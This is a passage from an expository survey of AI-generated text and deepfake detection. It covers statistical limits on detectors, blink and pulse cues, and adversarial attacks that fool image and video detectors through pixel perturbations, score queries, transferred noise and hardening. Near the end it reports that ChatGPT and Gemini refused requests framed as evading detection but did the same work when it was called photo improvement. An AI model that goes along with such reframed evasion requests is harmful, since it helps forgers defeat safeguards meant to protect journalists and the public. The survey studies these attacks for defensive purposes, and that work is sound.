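Grover's remaining advantage came from a trace that only a similar model can detect well. Like other language models, Grover writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each according to calculated probabilities. If it can choose any token, it occasionally picks an odd one. Because it was trained only on human text, it handles its own odd choices badly, and a long article drifts further and further from normal prose. Developers prevent this by excluding the least likely tokens, for example those that make up the bottom 4 per cent of the probability. Human writers sometimes make unlikely choices, and the chance that 100 tokens of human text all fall within the top 96 per cent is 0.96¹⁰⁰, or less than 2 per cent. An article with no unlikely choices is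 therefore almost certainly machine-written. To recognise such an article, a detector must estimate which tokens were unlikely under the generator's probabilities, and another Grover does this best.

Zellers and colleagues concluded that keeping strong generators private would leave defenders with little recourse, and they released Grover to researchers. They estimated that training the largest version cost $25,000, which a serious propagandist could afford anyway. The argument has merit, but it assumes that defenders know which generator they face. The copy of Grover used as a detector came from a slightly earlier stage of the same training run as the generator. With no examples from the large generator or a weaker relative, accuracy stayed near 50 per cent. Accuracy rose to about 78 per cent with a few dozen examples from the large generator and enough articles by a smaller Grover to bring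 the total to 5,000. Defenders also do badly if the attacker has the bigger model, as the lower left of the table shows.

### A limit on every detector, and a way around it

Goodfellow's theory ends with a generator whose output no discriminator can tell from real data. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) attacks the text detectors of the time and also works out what happens to detection as a generator approaches that point. The result uses the total variation distance, or TV, between human and machine text, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the human and machine probabilities of each possible text. The distance is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap.

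Whatever threshold a detector uses, its detection rate can exceed its false alarm rate by at most TV. The best possible curve of one rate against the other is therefore a straight line that starts at TV and climbs until it reaches 1. The area beneath it gives the bound:

AUC ≤ ½ + TV − TV²/2

If the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine text is 0.2, no detector can have an AUC above 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68. At a false alarm rate of 1 per cent, it can catch at most 21 per cent of machine text. To catch 90 per cent at that rate, a detector needs a TV of at least 0.89, so human and machine text must hardly overlap. The proof is not specific to text, so a detector's results on images can also be used to calculate a minimum TV. Hive's detector caught 85 per cent of manipulated faces at a false alarm rate of 1 per cent, so, sampling error aside, the TV between those faces and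 the genuine portraits is at least 0.84.

The bound is a theorem, but the claim that detection will keep getting harder also assumes that better models have smaller distances. Sadasivan and colleagues offered two pieces of evidence for this assumption. In a small artificial language, where they could calculate the distance exactly, larger models came closer to the true distribution. They also compared four sizes of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, with web text, and the estimated distance fell as the model grew. To make this calculation possible, they sorted all tokens into just five groups, which can hide differences between the texts but not add any. Their estimates therefore cannot exceed the real distances, and a fall in the estimates does not prove that the real distances fell. Developers can also keep the distance large by adding a watermark.

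Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, accepted the bound but disputed the conclusion. The bound applies to a single sample, and a defender often has many. For example, someone who suspects that a program runs a social media account can read hundreds of its posts. If the distributions of human and machine text differ at all, the distance between *sets* of samples grows towards 1 as the sets get larger, and the bound on the AUC rises with it.

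Suppose that 50 per cent of people's posts contain an exclamation mark, 60 per cent of a certain program's posts do, and the two are otherwise identical. The total variation distance (TV) between them is 0.1, and the AUC for a single post is 0.55, hardly better than guessing. With 100 posts from each account, a detector can count the posts with exclamation marks, which should number about 50 for a person and 60 for the program, give or take 5. The AUC rises to about 0.92, and with 400 posts it is above 0.99. Chakraborty and colleagues derived a formula in which the number of samples needed grows with 1/TV², so if a generator halves the distance, the defender needs four times as many.

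In tests on news and encyclopedia text, judging two passages from the same source together, instead of one, raised the AUC of a simple detector from 0.73 to 0.97. OpenAI's detectors and ZeroGPT improved from about 0.5 to 0.9 as passages got longer. Rewording the machine's text with another program lowered the performance of one of OpenAI's detectors by about 15 per cent, but longer passages still helped.

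The reply depends on the samples being independent and coming from one source. Chakraborty and colleagues showed that more samples are needed when they resemble each other, as sentences on the same topic do, and neighbouring frames of a video are far more alike than that. Both results also concern the best possible detector, which knows exactly how likely a person and the machine each are to produce any given text. Real detectors have to estimate this from examples, and Grover's results show that the estimate gets much worse when the examples come from the wrong generator. A platform that suspects an account of running on a language model can wait for more posts, but an editor with a single photograph from a stranger has only one sample, so the bound applies in full.

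## Blinking and pulse as signs of a fake video

A person's face moves and changes colour even when they sit still, and a fake video has to reproduce those changes from frame to frame. In 2018 and 2019 researchers published detectors that looked for two of them, blinking and the pulse. Many fakes now show both. Forgers may have learned about blinking from the research, but they didn't need to know about pulse detection for their fakes to show a pulse.

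### Why early face swaps rarely blinked

In early 2018, a program called DeepFake, which puts one person's face onto another person in a video, became publicly available. Siwei Lyu, a computer scientist then at the University at Albany in New York, heard about such fakes from a colleague at a conference. In a podcast interview, Forcepoint's *Back from the Archives*, he recalls that his group had its first detection method three or four months later.

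The method relied on blinking. Healthy adults blink every 2 to 10 seconds, and a blink usually lasts between 0.1 and 0.4 seconds. DeepFake learned what a person looked like from photographs. In *In Ictu Oculi*, Li, Chang and Lyu estimated that a photograph taken at a random moment has about a 7.5 per cent chance of catching a blink, and people seldom publish the ones that do. A generator trained on hardly any images of closed eyes has trouble producing them.

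Their program finds the face in each frame, straightens it and cuts out the eyes. One neural network turns each eye picture into a set of measurements. A second, which keeps a memory of earlier frames, estimates the probability that the eye is closed. The memory helps because an eye that has just reopened will probably stay open for the next few frames. On test videos containing 32 blinks, the program told open eyes from closed ones with an AUC of 0.99. A network without the memory scored 0.98, and a simple measurement of the gap between the eyelids scored 0.79. These scores measure only how well the program tells whether eyes are open or closed, which is the first step in recognising a fake.

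The researchers then counted blinks in 49 genuine clips, mainly from interviews and presentations, and in 49 fakes made with DeepFake. People blinked 34.1 times a minute in the genuine clips, compared with 3.4 times in the fakes. Every fake fell below 10 blinks a minute, which the researchers took as the average for a normal adult.

That is a large difference, but the paper does not report how many genuine clips also fell below 10, so it gives no false alarm rate. The clips lasted about ten seconds each, and someone who blinks ten times a minute at random moments will not blink at all in nearly one in five ten-second clips. Lyu's article for general readers, *Detecting 'Deepfake' Videos in the Blink of an Eye*, gives a detection rate of over 95 per cent, also without a false alarm rate.

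### Did the paper teach fakes to blink?

The paper described the fault and its cause, and nearly explained how to fix it. Li and colleagues called blinking "a relatively easy cue" and expected skilled forgers to add it by editing the video afterwards or training on more data. Lyu was more specific in his article, writing that forgers could train on pictures of closed eyes or on video. He did not regard the detection method as a permanent solution.

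In June 2019 Lyu reported in TIME's *'Deepfakes' Are Videos Designed to Trick You Into Thinking They're Real* (2019) that "the latest generation of deepfakes has adapted" and that his group had moved on to other cues. This is the best dated account because Lyu was examining new fakes at the time. It places the change within about a year of the paper but doesn't give a cause. Verizon's *Media Forensics*, an undated company article, links the change to the paper. It reports that fakes began to blink more normally after Lyu published, and quotes him as saying that people "very quickly take note" of a new detection algorithm. University at Buffalo's *How to stop AI deepfakes from sinking society — and science* (2023), a summary of his remarks to Nature, again described a blinking problem that generators had since fixed, but didn't mention the paper.

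None of these accounts gives blink rates for the later fakes, or any evidence of what the makers of face-swapping software had read.

Fakes could have started blinking for other reasons. In its 2018 article on the research, Gizmodo mentioned a new system, Deep Video Portraits, that already transferred an actor's blinks and gaze to the face it was animating. The article also noted that earlier papers had proposed missing blinks as a sign of a fake, so Lyu's group was not the first to reveal it. Developers also had a reason to fix the fault because a face that stares for a minute looks strange. And the easiest way to get thousands of pictures of one person is to take them from a video, which includes the blinks. Publication may well have hastened the change, but it is hard to believe that fakes would still not blink today without it.

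Lyu later had a similar experience with eye reflections. Both eyes in a portrait face roughly the same scene, so their highlights should nearly match, but in faces generated by GANs they often did not. He told Forcepoint that a forger could copy one eye's reflection to the other, but the copy would be too exact, because two eyes a few centimetres apart see slightly different views. A newer generation of GANs largely corrected the fault, which he attributed to more training data. He also said that publishing a detection method lets the makers of generators improve their algorithms, so publication may have contributed too.

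### How a camera reads a pulse

Lyu's group had hoped to find signs of life harder to imitate than a blink, and a heartbeat seemed to be one. Blood absorbs more light than the tissue around it, so the light the face reflects changes as the amount of blood in the skin rises and falls with each beat. Measuring a pulse this way from ordinary video is called remote photoplethysmography. Binghamton University, where two of the inventors of a pulse-based detector worked, compares the technique to the clip a doctor puts on a patient's fingertip.

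The colour change is too small to see, and random errors hide it in any single pixel. A program averages the red, green and blue values over a large area of skin to get three numbers per frame. Over about ten seconds, these numbers form three wavy lines, and the program looks for the strongest regular rhythm within the range of human heart rates. A rhythm of one cycle per second is a pulse of 60 beats per minute.

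Changes in the room's lighting also make the lines rise and fall, usually by much more than the pulse does. One widely used method removes them by combining the colours. It divides each colour's value by its average over the clip, to give R, G and B, and calculates

X = 3R − 2G and Y = 1.5R + G − 1.5B

pulse signal = X − αY

where α is the size of the variation in X divided by the size of the variation in Y. If a lamp brightens and all three colours rise by 1 per cent, X and Y both rise by 0.01. As long as lighting causes most of the variation, α is close to 1 and the two changes cancel. A pulse affects the colours unequally, so it survives the subtraction. If green alone fell by 1 per cent, for instance, X would rise by 0.02 and Y would fall by 0.01, leaving a change of about 0.03.

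### FakeCatcher and its expiry date

Ciftci, Demir and Yin argued in *FakeCatcher* (2019) that generators do not preserve pulse signals. They compared a pulse to the mark on a genuine banknote, which counterfeiters cannot reproduce because they do not know how the mark is made.

FakeCatcher looks for colour changes caused by the pulse, without measuring heart rate. It divides the middle of the face into 32 small areas and extracts a colour signal from each over 128 frames, roughly four seconds. It then arranges the signals and the strengths of their rhythms as a kind of image. In a real face, the same heartbeat drives the colour changes in every area, so the signals should agree with one another and remain steady over time. A small neural network classifies each image as real or fake, and the program combines the results to classify the whole video.

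| Videos tested | Share labelled correctly | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face Forensics (one method of forgery) | 96% | 98% | 6% |
| Celeb-DF (celebrity face swaps) | 92% | 99% | 24% |
| Videos collected from the web | 91% | 97% | 15% |

Ciftci and colleagues used 60 per cent of the 142 web videos for training, so the last row covers fewer than 60 videos. The false alarm rates would also be a serious problem for a platform where nearly all videos are genuine. When the researchers trained the detector only on Face Forensics and tested it on the web videos, it was right 68 per cent of the time. Training it on four forgery methods instead of one raised this to 85 per cent.

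Ciftci and colleagues wanted to build "BioGAN", a GAN with an extra discriminator that would reward the generator for preserving biological signals. They wrote that this would put "an expiration date" on FakeCatcher, their own detector. Building it was difficult because adversarial training needs a differentiable score, meaning that a program can calculate how the score responds to a tiny change in each pixel. Many signal-processing steps are not differentiable. Rounding, for example, turns both 2.6 and 2.7 into 3, so the result doesn't indicate which way the generator's output should change. The team would have had to replace the steps in their detector with smooth approximations, which they described as "not straightforward".

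This obstacle makes an attack harder but not impossible, since reinforcement learning needs only a detector's score. Researchers have built systems that add a pulse to a synthetic face or alter the pulse in a real one, but most fakes with a pulse acquired it without such a system.

### A pulse that nobody added

Peter Eisert of Humboldt University in Berlin and his colleagues filmed twelve people in a studio under steady white light, while sensors recorded some of their heartbeats. They made 858 fakes by swapping faces between the videos, training a separate program for each pair of people. They made another 32 with DeepFaceLive, an open-source tool that swaps faces in real time. *Deepfakes now come with a realistic heartbeat, making them harder to unmask* (Dijkstra, 2025) reports that the researchers were surprised to find a pulse in the fakes, because they had not added one.

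The pulse in the fakes came from the person filmed. In genuine videos, the heart rate read from the face differed from the sensor's reading by an average of 1.8 beats per minute. In the two sets of fakes, it differed from the filmed person's rate by 1.9 and 3.2 beats. Heart rates in the fakes also tended to rise and fall with those in their source videos, with a median correlation of 0.55 for the 858 swaps and 0.89 for the DeepFaceLive videos. A correlation of 0.55 is moderate, but people sitting in a studio have fairly constant heart rates, which leaves little variation to match.

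A face swap redraws the face in each frame of a video from the original face in that frame. If the original skin is very slightly redder in one frame, the new face tends to be slightly redder too. The forger therefore does not need to know how to create a pulse, because the genuine video already contains one. Relative to the noise, though, the pulse in the fakes was about a quarter weaker than in the originals.

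The fakes came from high-quality footage of only twelve people, and results on older public collections were less consistent. In FaceForensics++, a larger and heavily compressed successor to FaceForensics, the correlations between fakes and their sources ranged from −0.23 to 0.91. The Berlin researchers think that earlier studies missed the inherited pulse because they used poor-quality video. They also found plausible heart rates in most fakes from a Korean collection published in 2021, so good face swaps may have had a pulse for years before anyone looked for it carefully.

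Yang, Ouzar and Boubchir ran a similar test in *Beyond Ambiguous Visual Cues* (2026), using 198 recordings of 81 people who had worn pulse sensors. They made 594 face swaps and 594 fakes by motion transfer, which makes the person in one video copy the head and face movements of someone in another. The table compares the pulse read from each video with the sensor's record of the original person.

| Type of video | Average heart rate error (beats per minute) | Match with the sensor's waveform (1 is perfect) |
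|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 3.1 | 0.75 |
| Face swap | 5.7 | 0.67 |
| Motion transfer | 12.5 | 0.47 |

Face swaps kept a good part of the pulse, while motion transfer lost most of it. The errors are larger than in Berlin even for genuine videos, probably because these recordings had much lower resolution. So a missing pulse can still help identify a fake, but only for some kinds of fake and only if the video is good enough to show a pulse.

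### What the pulse detectors were really measuring

If face swaps inherit a pulse, it is odd that detectors looking for a missing pulse did so well on them. An experiment in the FakeCatcher paper suggests that the detectors may have been picking up something other than a pulse. The researchers tried to identify the fake in each pair of videos using only rhythms within a certain range of speeds. They were right 89 per cent of the time with rhythms of 63 to 182 beats per minute, the range that contains most human heart rates, and 95 per cent of the time with rhythms above 280 beats per minute.

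Harraq (2026), in *Pulse or Provenance?*, followed this up by testing simple detectors that use the colour formula given above on 22 methods of forgery. Some of the fakes were talking faces, which animate a single photograph to match a voice recording and so cannot inherit a pulse from a source video. Pulse detectors should work best on these fakes, and they were nearly perfect, but they did equally well when they measured the background instead of the face.

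| Type of fake | AUC, colour signal from the face | AUC, from the background | AUC, face at heart-rate speeds only | AUC, face at faster speeds only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talking face | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.943 | 0.992 |
| Face made to follow another person's movements | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.809 | 0.996 |
| Face swap | 0.888 | 0.720 | 0.547 | 0.798 |

The detectors were responding to a very fast frame-to-frame flicker in colour, which the generators introduced across the whole picture, including areas such as walls that have no pulse. On face swaps, detection using only colour changes at heart-rate speeds was barely better than guessing, as one would expect if swaps inherit a pulse. A program designed to measure pulse had an AUC of 0.87 on talking-face fakes, worse than the cruder formula.

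Harraq also altered the colour signals to see what would change the verdicts. Before any alteration, 2.0 per cent of the talking faces passed as genuine. Adding an artificial pulse raised this only to 2.5 per cent, while removing the fastest flicker raised it to 97 per cent. Harraq altered the extracted signals, not the videos, so a forger would still have to produce the same effect in a finished video without spoiling it. Adding the same kind of flicker to genuine signals made almost all of them look fake.

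To find where the flicker came from, Harraq regenerated genuine videos. Animating a face from one frame of its own video added the flicker, but rebuilding every frame from itself added almost none, which helps to explain why face swaps have less of it. After training on one collection, the simple detectors also labelled over 99 per cent of the genuine videos in a different collection as fake, so they had largely learned where a video came from.

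These tests did not include FakeCatcher, which compares many areas of the face and may pick up more than flicker. But they suggest that the usual explanation of how such detectors work was partly wrong. A forger who believed that explanation and worked to give the faces in his videos a pulse would have gained almost nothing. Harraq's correct explanation is more useful to forgers, but also to anyone about to rely on one of these detectors in a newsroom or a court.

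### What publication changed

Lyu's paper on blinking is the better candidate for deliberate use by makers of fake videos. It described a visible fault that face-swap makers could fix just by using different pictures. The evidence that they used the paper is Lyu's own account and the order of events, but both are also consistent with the fakes having improved for other reasons. If Lyu had kept the cue secret, it might have remained useful for some months longer, although earlier papers or any attentive viewer could have revealed it.

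The evidence for incidental improvement is much stronger for the pulse. FakeCatcher's inventors published a plan for defeating it, but the same face-swapping program would have produced the same heartbeat whether the forger had studied the plan or never heard of FakeCatcher. Secrecy would have protected nothing and might have done harm, since Eisert's team and Harraq could question the theory only because its inventors had published it, along with the awkward result about fast rhythms. BBC Science Focus quotes Eisert as calling it "the fate of all deepfake detectors" that a method which worked two years ago begins to fail.

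His team has nevertheless proposed another cue. Blood reaches different parts of the face at slightly different moments, and the fakes did not reproduce this pattern realistically. A detector trained on maps of local blood flow reached an AUC of 0.874 on part of the team's own collection. The researchers call the result preliminary and warn that an attacker may try to imitate the pattern. They plan to make such fakes themselves to train against them. An attacker might also reproduce the pattern without trying, because face swaps already copy the overall colour changes of the original skin, and a program that copied them more faithfully might carry over the delays as well.

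The flicker that Harraq identified could also disappear without any effort by forgers. *Deepfakes leveled up in 2025* (Lyu, 2026) reports that video generators designed to keep a scene consistent from frame to frame have removed the visible flicker and the distortions around the eyes and jaw that once gave fakes away. The same design may also weaken the faint flicker that only a detector can measure.

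## How much access a forger needs

Face-swapped videos came to carry a pulse signal without anyone trying to fool a pulse detector. Researchers have also simulated forgers who do try to fool a detector, and have varied how much access the forgers have. A forger may have the whole detector, only its scores, no access to it, or a list of reasons why the picture looks fake.

### A forger who holds the detector

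In *Evading Deepfake-Image Detectors with White- and Black-Box Attacks*, Carlini and Farid (2020) attacked one of the best image detectors of the time. Wang and colleagues had trained it on 720,000 images, half real and half from a single GAN, yet it also recognised fakes from ten other generators.

An attacker with full access can use the same pixel-by-pixel calculation as GAN training, but to change the finished picture instead of the generator, so that its "fake" score falls. Each change can be too small to see because the effects of many changes add up. Each test picture had 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 150,528 values. If moving one value by a single brightness level shifts the score by 0.00001, moving them all in the right direction lowers it by about 1.5, more than the whole scale from 0 to 1. If the directions are random, as in ordinary noise, most of the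 shifts cancel and the typical total is 0.00001 × √150,528, or about 0.004. Real networks don't add up their inputs this simply, but the approximation is reasonable for tiny changes.

Carlini and Farid tried several attacks on the detector.

| What the attacker had | Change to the fakes | AUC before | AUC after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full access | Colour values move by at most one level out of 255 | 0.97 | 0.0005 |
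| Full access | One small visible patch, the same on every picture | 0.97 | 0.08 |
| Full access | One altered setting inside the generator | 0.99 | 0.17 |
| No access | One-level changes worked out on a different detector | 0.96 | 0.22 |

An AUC of 0.0005 means that a fake outscored a genuine picture about once in 2,000 comparisons. Reversing the verdicts would not have fixed the detector, because unaltered fakes still scored high. The one-level changes have to be calculated separately for each picture, which took less than a tenth of a second. The patch and the generator setting need calculating only once, but the patch is easy to see and the setting works only for faces from one generator.

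Changes about ten times smaller than those that fool object-recognition networks were enough to fool the detector. A little noise doesn't stop a cat from looking like a cat, but it may be at least as large as the difference between a good fake and a photograph. When Carlini and Farid averaged the successful changes, they saw a regular grid that lined up with the 8-by-8 blocks of JPEG compression. They suspected, but had not confirmed, that the detector had partly learned compression traces in its training images.

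They could also make genuine photographs look fake to the detector, which would help anyone trying to discredit a real picture, but this took more changes. To get half of the pictures mislabelled, they had to change almost 7 per cent of the pixels in genuine photographs, compared with 1 per cent in fakes.

### A forger who sees only the scores

In *Adversarial Deepfakes* (2020), Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues attacked video detectors frame by frame. They altered 280 fake videos from FaceForensics++ and counted the frames that two detectors, XceptionNet and MesoNet, then labelled real. The attacker had full access to the detector in half of the experiments and could only query it for its probabilities in the others.

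| Attack | XceptionNet, uncompressed video | XceptionNet, compressed | MesoNet, uncompressed | MesoNet, compressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full access, basic version | 99.9% | 58.5% | 98.2% | 92.7% |
| Full access, designed to survive compression | 99.9% | 98.2% | 99.7% | 99.5% |
| Scores only, basic version | 94.7% | 63.7% | 85.9% | 78.2% |
| Scores only, designed to survive compression | 96.2% | 83.9% | 86.4% | 78.3% |

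Video sites compress what users upload, which wipes out some of the forger's small changes. A forger who allows for this in advance succeeds almost as often.

The attacker who succeeded 78 per cent of the time knew how the detector found and cropped faces, and could query it without limit. The press, including Digital Trends in *Inside the rapidly escalating war between deepfakes and deepfake detectors*, reported the figure as the success rate of an attacker who knew nothing about the detector. The version of the attack designed to survive compression needed an average of 2,153 queries per frame, or about 646,000 for a ten-second clip at 30 frames per second. Lowd and Meek's spammer could use 100,000 test messages to get millions of messages through, but this forger needs several times as many queries for a single clip. Neekhara, Dolhansky and colleagues (2020) concluded in *Adversarial Threats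 to DeepFake Detection*, a follow-up with Facebook researchers, that an operator could easily stop the attack by limiting queries and hiding the raw scores.

Hussain and colleagues also attacked a detector that examines seven frames together. With full access they fooled it completely, though they had to change the frames more. With access only to its scores, they succeeded on 88 per cent of uncompressed sequences but just 51 per cent of compressed ones. A detector that compares frames seems harder for an outsider to fool, at least when the video is compressed.

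Neekhara and his colleagues declined to publish their code. He told Digital Trends that videos made with it might get past detectors that social media companies were using, and that his team was working with the people who built such systems. Carlini and Farid also withheld their code, to make misuse harder, "however marginally". The effect on a skilled attacker does seem marginal, since both papers set out the mathematics and later researchers took similar attacks from a public software library. Withholding may do more good when a tool is ready to use. Neekhara and his colleagues made single noise patterns that anyone could add to every frame of any video without understanding how they worked. In at least 75 per cent of cases, the best pattern fooled three detectors that had not been used to make it, though the noise was easier to see than changes tailored to each frame.

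### A forger with no access

To attack Wang's detector without access to it, Carlini and Farid trained their own. It was smaller and simpler than Wang's, made about three times as many errors, and had an AUC of only 0.85. They altered fakes until their detector's AUC fell to 0.003, then gave the same pictures to Wang's detector, whose AUC fell to 0.22. The attack transferred because detectors trained on similar fakes and photographs tend to separate them in similar ways.

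Carlini and Farid had no access to the program or its verdicts, but they knew what it had been trained on. They trained their own detector on fakes from the GAN that Wang and colleagues had used, and on the photographs that GAN had learned from. An attacker who had to guess at the training data might do worse.

Transfer is harder with video because detectors find and crop the face in different ways before analyzing it. Neekhara and colleagues tested four detectors from the top three entries in the Deepfake Detection Challenge, whose winners had published their designs and training methods. The researchers altered 200 videos, half fake and half genuine, to reverse one detector's classifications, then ran the other three on them. Their improved attack accounted for differences in cropping and image processing.

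| Detector used to build the attack | Success against that detector | Success against the other three, basic attack | Success against the other three, improved attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selim Seferbekov's | 100% | 39–60% | 62–89% |
| NTechLab's | 100% | 50–94% | 72–99% |
| Team WM's first | 100% | 12–13% | 34–49% |
| Team WM's second | 100% | 16–22% | 35–48% |

Fooling NTechLab's detector took the largest changes, but those changes also worked best against other detectors. Nicks and colleagues found a similar pattern with text. Training a language model to evade OpenAI's detector helped it evade other detectors more than training it against a weak detector did. Publishing a strong detector may therefore put users of other detectors at risk, as well as its own users.

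The choice of practice detector also matters for still images. In *RAID*, Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues (2025) attacked seven detectors. With full access, they cut the AUC to 0.00 for five detectors and to 0.03 and 0.05 for the other two. Without access, the result depended on how closely the practice detector was related to the target. Three of the detectors rely on CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained on pictures and their captions. Changes that fooled one of these nearly always defeated the other two, but two detectors of an older design still had an AUC of at least 0.93.

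A forger who doesn't know what kind of detector he faces can design changes to fool several kinds at once. When the researchers designed changes to fool six of the detectors together, the AUC of the seventh fell to between 0.02 and 0.36. Random noise of the same strength did far less damage, as expected, because random changes tend to cancel out. Wittel and Wu's warning against a "mono-culture" of spam filters also applies to fake-media detectors, but using varied detectors offers less protection when a forger can practise on a varied group.

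Eddoubi and colleagues then tested five recent detectors that other teams had built independently. Changes designed to fool the original seven cut these five detectors' AUCs by 20 to 81 per cent. DDA fell from 0.93 to 0.34, and Effort, the detector used on the RealGen pictures, fell from 0.70 to 0.56. The changes were not subtle, so a forger who needs a clean-looking picture would have to use weaker ones, which also lowered every detector's score but usually by less.

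The team published 216,000 altered images so that developers could test their own detectors. The test can show that a detector is not robust, but a detector that passes may still be fooled by an attack designed specifically for it. Publishing the images seems less risky than releasing a program that alters them, because forgers can't use the published images to disguise their own.

Attacks built against other detectors can also work on commercial ones, though the damage can be smaller. *Adversarial Robustness of AI-Generated Image Detectors in the Real World* (2024) reports a test of Hive's online detector on images altered to fool four other detectors. On two sets of 100 images, the detector's AUC fell from 1.00 to 0.74 and from 0.98 to 0.79. At the threshold Hive recommends, a stronger change helped the forger less than a weaker one. In one set, Hive recognised 72 per cent of the fakes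 after the weaker change and 82 per cent after the stronger, probably because the added noise began to look artificial. Hive confirmed the results.

### Hardened and newer detectors

Developers can harden a detector by adding correctly labelled attacked pictures to its training examples. Serrano, Umlil and Thomas (2026), in *Deepfake detectors are DUMB*, tried this at the technology company Thales with five detector designs and three attacks. They trained every detector on the FaceForensics++ collection, then tested it on pictures from that collection and on celebrity face swaps from another. The table shows the average share of attacked pictures that the detectors mislabelled, for the hardening method that worked best on FaceForensics++ pictures.

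| Pictures, and the detector the attacker practised on | Ordinary detectors | Hardened detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar collection, same design | 86% | 16% |
| Familiar collection, different design | 69% | 14% |
| Unfamiliar collection, same design | 53% | 56% |
| Unfamiliar collection, different design | 56% | 54% |

Hardening the detectors worked very well on the familiar collection but did almost nothing on the unfamiliar one. Some methods even increased the attacker's success there, in one case from 53 to 66 per cent. Serrano and colleagues use the unfamiliar collection to represent an attacker who lacks the defender's data. But the detectors were not trained on that collection, so some of their errors are probably due to the unfamiliar faces rather than the attack.

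The researchers calculated the attacks against the ordinary detectors, before hardening, so the 16 per cent applies only to an attacker with an out-of-date copy. Someone with the hardened detector could calculate new changes against it. Hardening did not damage detection of unattacked pictures. The AUC for these stayed at about 0.95 on the familiar collection and rose slightly, from 0.80 to about 0.82, on the other.

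A second approach is to change the cues. Shahjahan, Ben Hamza and colleagues (2026), in *On Improving Robustness of Deepfake Image Detectors*, first tested seven detectors from 2024 and 2025 against an attack that Abdullah and colleagues had introduced in 2024. The attack adjusts the generator itself, rather than adding noise, until its pictures fool a stand-in detector, so it also needs no access to the detectors it targets. Accuracy ranged from 49 per cent to 82 per cent, the 82 achieved by a detector called D³, where guessing gives 50.

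The team had observed that existing attacks disturb a picture's simpler statistics but leave the more complicated ones unchanged. They then rebuilt D³ to rely less on what a picture shows and more on detailed statistics of its noise, and its accuracy rose to 97 per cent. This is promising, but an attacker who reads the paper knows which statistics to imitate next, just as entrants in the HUGO contest knew which statistics its designers had left unprotected. The attack may also not explain all of the original weakness, since D³ scored 81 per cent on images from the same family of generator in a test that controlled only for subject and picture quality.

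Forgers may not need to attack an outdated detector. In 2020, Carlini and Farid attacked a detector that Eddoubi and colleagues later tested on images from four newer generators. Its AUC on the unaltered images was 0.46. Retraining raised it to 0.99, and an attack with full access to the detector then reduced it to 0.00.

Pirogov and Artemev (2025), in *Evaluating Deepfake Detectors in the Wild*, found the same weakness in face-swap detectors. They work for Sumsub, which sells identity checks, and they made more than 500,000 fakes with two popular face-swapping tools. Fewer than half of the six public detectors they tested had an AUC above 0.60, and the worst scored 0.50, which is no better than guessing. Ordinary compression or a face-sharpening tool could lower the results much further.

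A forger can also try another picture if a detector catches the first. Carlini and Farid describe a 17-year-old American who invented a congressional candidate, gave him a computer-generated portrait, and got Twitter to verify the account. Wang's detector gave that portrait an 87 per cent chance of being fake and, after an invisible change to the image, a 99 per cent chance of being real. But the student could have used any plausible face. Against a detector that catches 90 per cent of fakes, he would have needed to try ten portraits on average.

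### A forger who asks a chatbot what looks wrong

In experiments by Kim and colleagues, the forger has ChatGPT or Gemini criticise a manipulated face and then correct it. He needs no technical skill and no access to the detectors he wants to beat. Before showing the chatbots any face, the researchers asked them how they would recognise a fake in general, then had them apply those criteria to each picture.

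The chatbots refused requests that openly mentioned evading detection, but generally accepted the same work when it was described as improving a photo. Correcting a picture cost 13 cents with ChatGPT's tool and 20 cents with Gemini's.

At the strict setting, where the false alarm rate is 1 per cent, the corrections cut the deepfake detectors' average detection rate from 66 per cent to almost nothing. The first average counts three versions of one detector as a single entry, and it is lowered by M2F2-Det, which caught only 31 of the 100 original faces. The others caught between 75 and 85, so the corrections also defeated detectors that had worked well on the originals.

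The explanations themselves may have contributed little to it. The researchers also tried less specific requests, and the table shows the average detection rate at the strict setting after each one.

| Request to the image tool | Older Qwen | Newer Qwen | ChatGPT | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduce the picture | 57% | 58% | not tested | not tested |
| One sentence asking for realism, naming no fault | 10% | 2% | 3% | 0% |
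| A fixed list of common faults | 6% | 13% | 3% | 2% |
| The chatbot's reasons for that picture | not tested | not tested | 1% | 0% |

With Qwen, the one-sentence request named no faults, but it did almost as well as the list of faults on the older version and much better on the newer one. The large gap between reproducing a picture and correcting a list of faults is therefore weak evidence that naming the faults mattered. The researchers think the newer version followed the detailed list too literally and exaggerated details such as skin pores, which the detectors could then pick up. Asking a capable image tool for a realistic photograph, and not just a copy, mattered most.

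A detection service would gain little protection against this forger by refusing to explain its verdicts, because he can get explanations elsewhere or do without them. The target detector's own explanations might help him more than a chatbot's, but the experiment did not test that. Kim and colleagues printed their requests in full and posted code to reproduce their results. Withholding the requests would have protected very little, since a request of one ordinary sentence works.

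The forger still has to keep the face recognisable as the person he wants to impersonate. The researchers checked this with a commercial face-matching service. Gemini's corrected faces usually matched the originals, but ChatGPT's did so less often. Faces corrected using targeted reasons kept their identity slightly less well than those corrected using the fixed list, probably because the targeted reasons led to changes in the eyes, nose and jaw, which face-matching programs also rely on.

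ChatGPT's corrections, like Gemini's, left traces that Hive's detector for fully generated images caught mainly at its loose setting. It flagged 93 of the 100 faces at that setting and 15 at the strict one. Results were similar for general pictures that were AI-generated from the start. After ChatGPT reworked them from a short request, Hive's detection rate fell from 83 to 14 per cent at the strict setting, but only from 94 to 90 per cent at the loose one. The reworked pictures still scored higher than most photographs, but most scored below the strict threshold.

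The loose setting is more useful where fakes are common. Suppose an insurance investigator thinks a portrait is as likely to be a ChatGPT-corrected fake as a genuine photograph. Hive flags 93 per cent of such fakes and 10 per cent of genuine portraits, so a flag raises the probability of a fake from 50 to about 90 per cent. On a platform, where fakes are rare, nearly all flags would be wrong.

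## Restricting who may use a deepfake detector

In those experiments, the researchers decided how much access the forgers had to the detector. Outside the laboratory, the detector's owner decides, and rules that keep forgers out usually keep out some journalists too. Leibowicz and colleagues examined this choice for the Partnership on AI, which brings together technology companies, news organisations and civil society groups. They held three workshops with ten people, including newsroom researchers, policy staff at large technology companies and human rights specialists.

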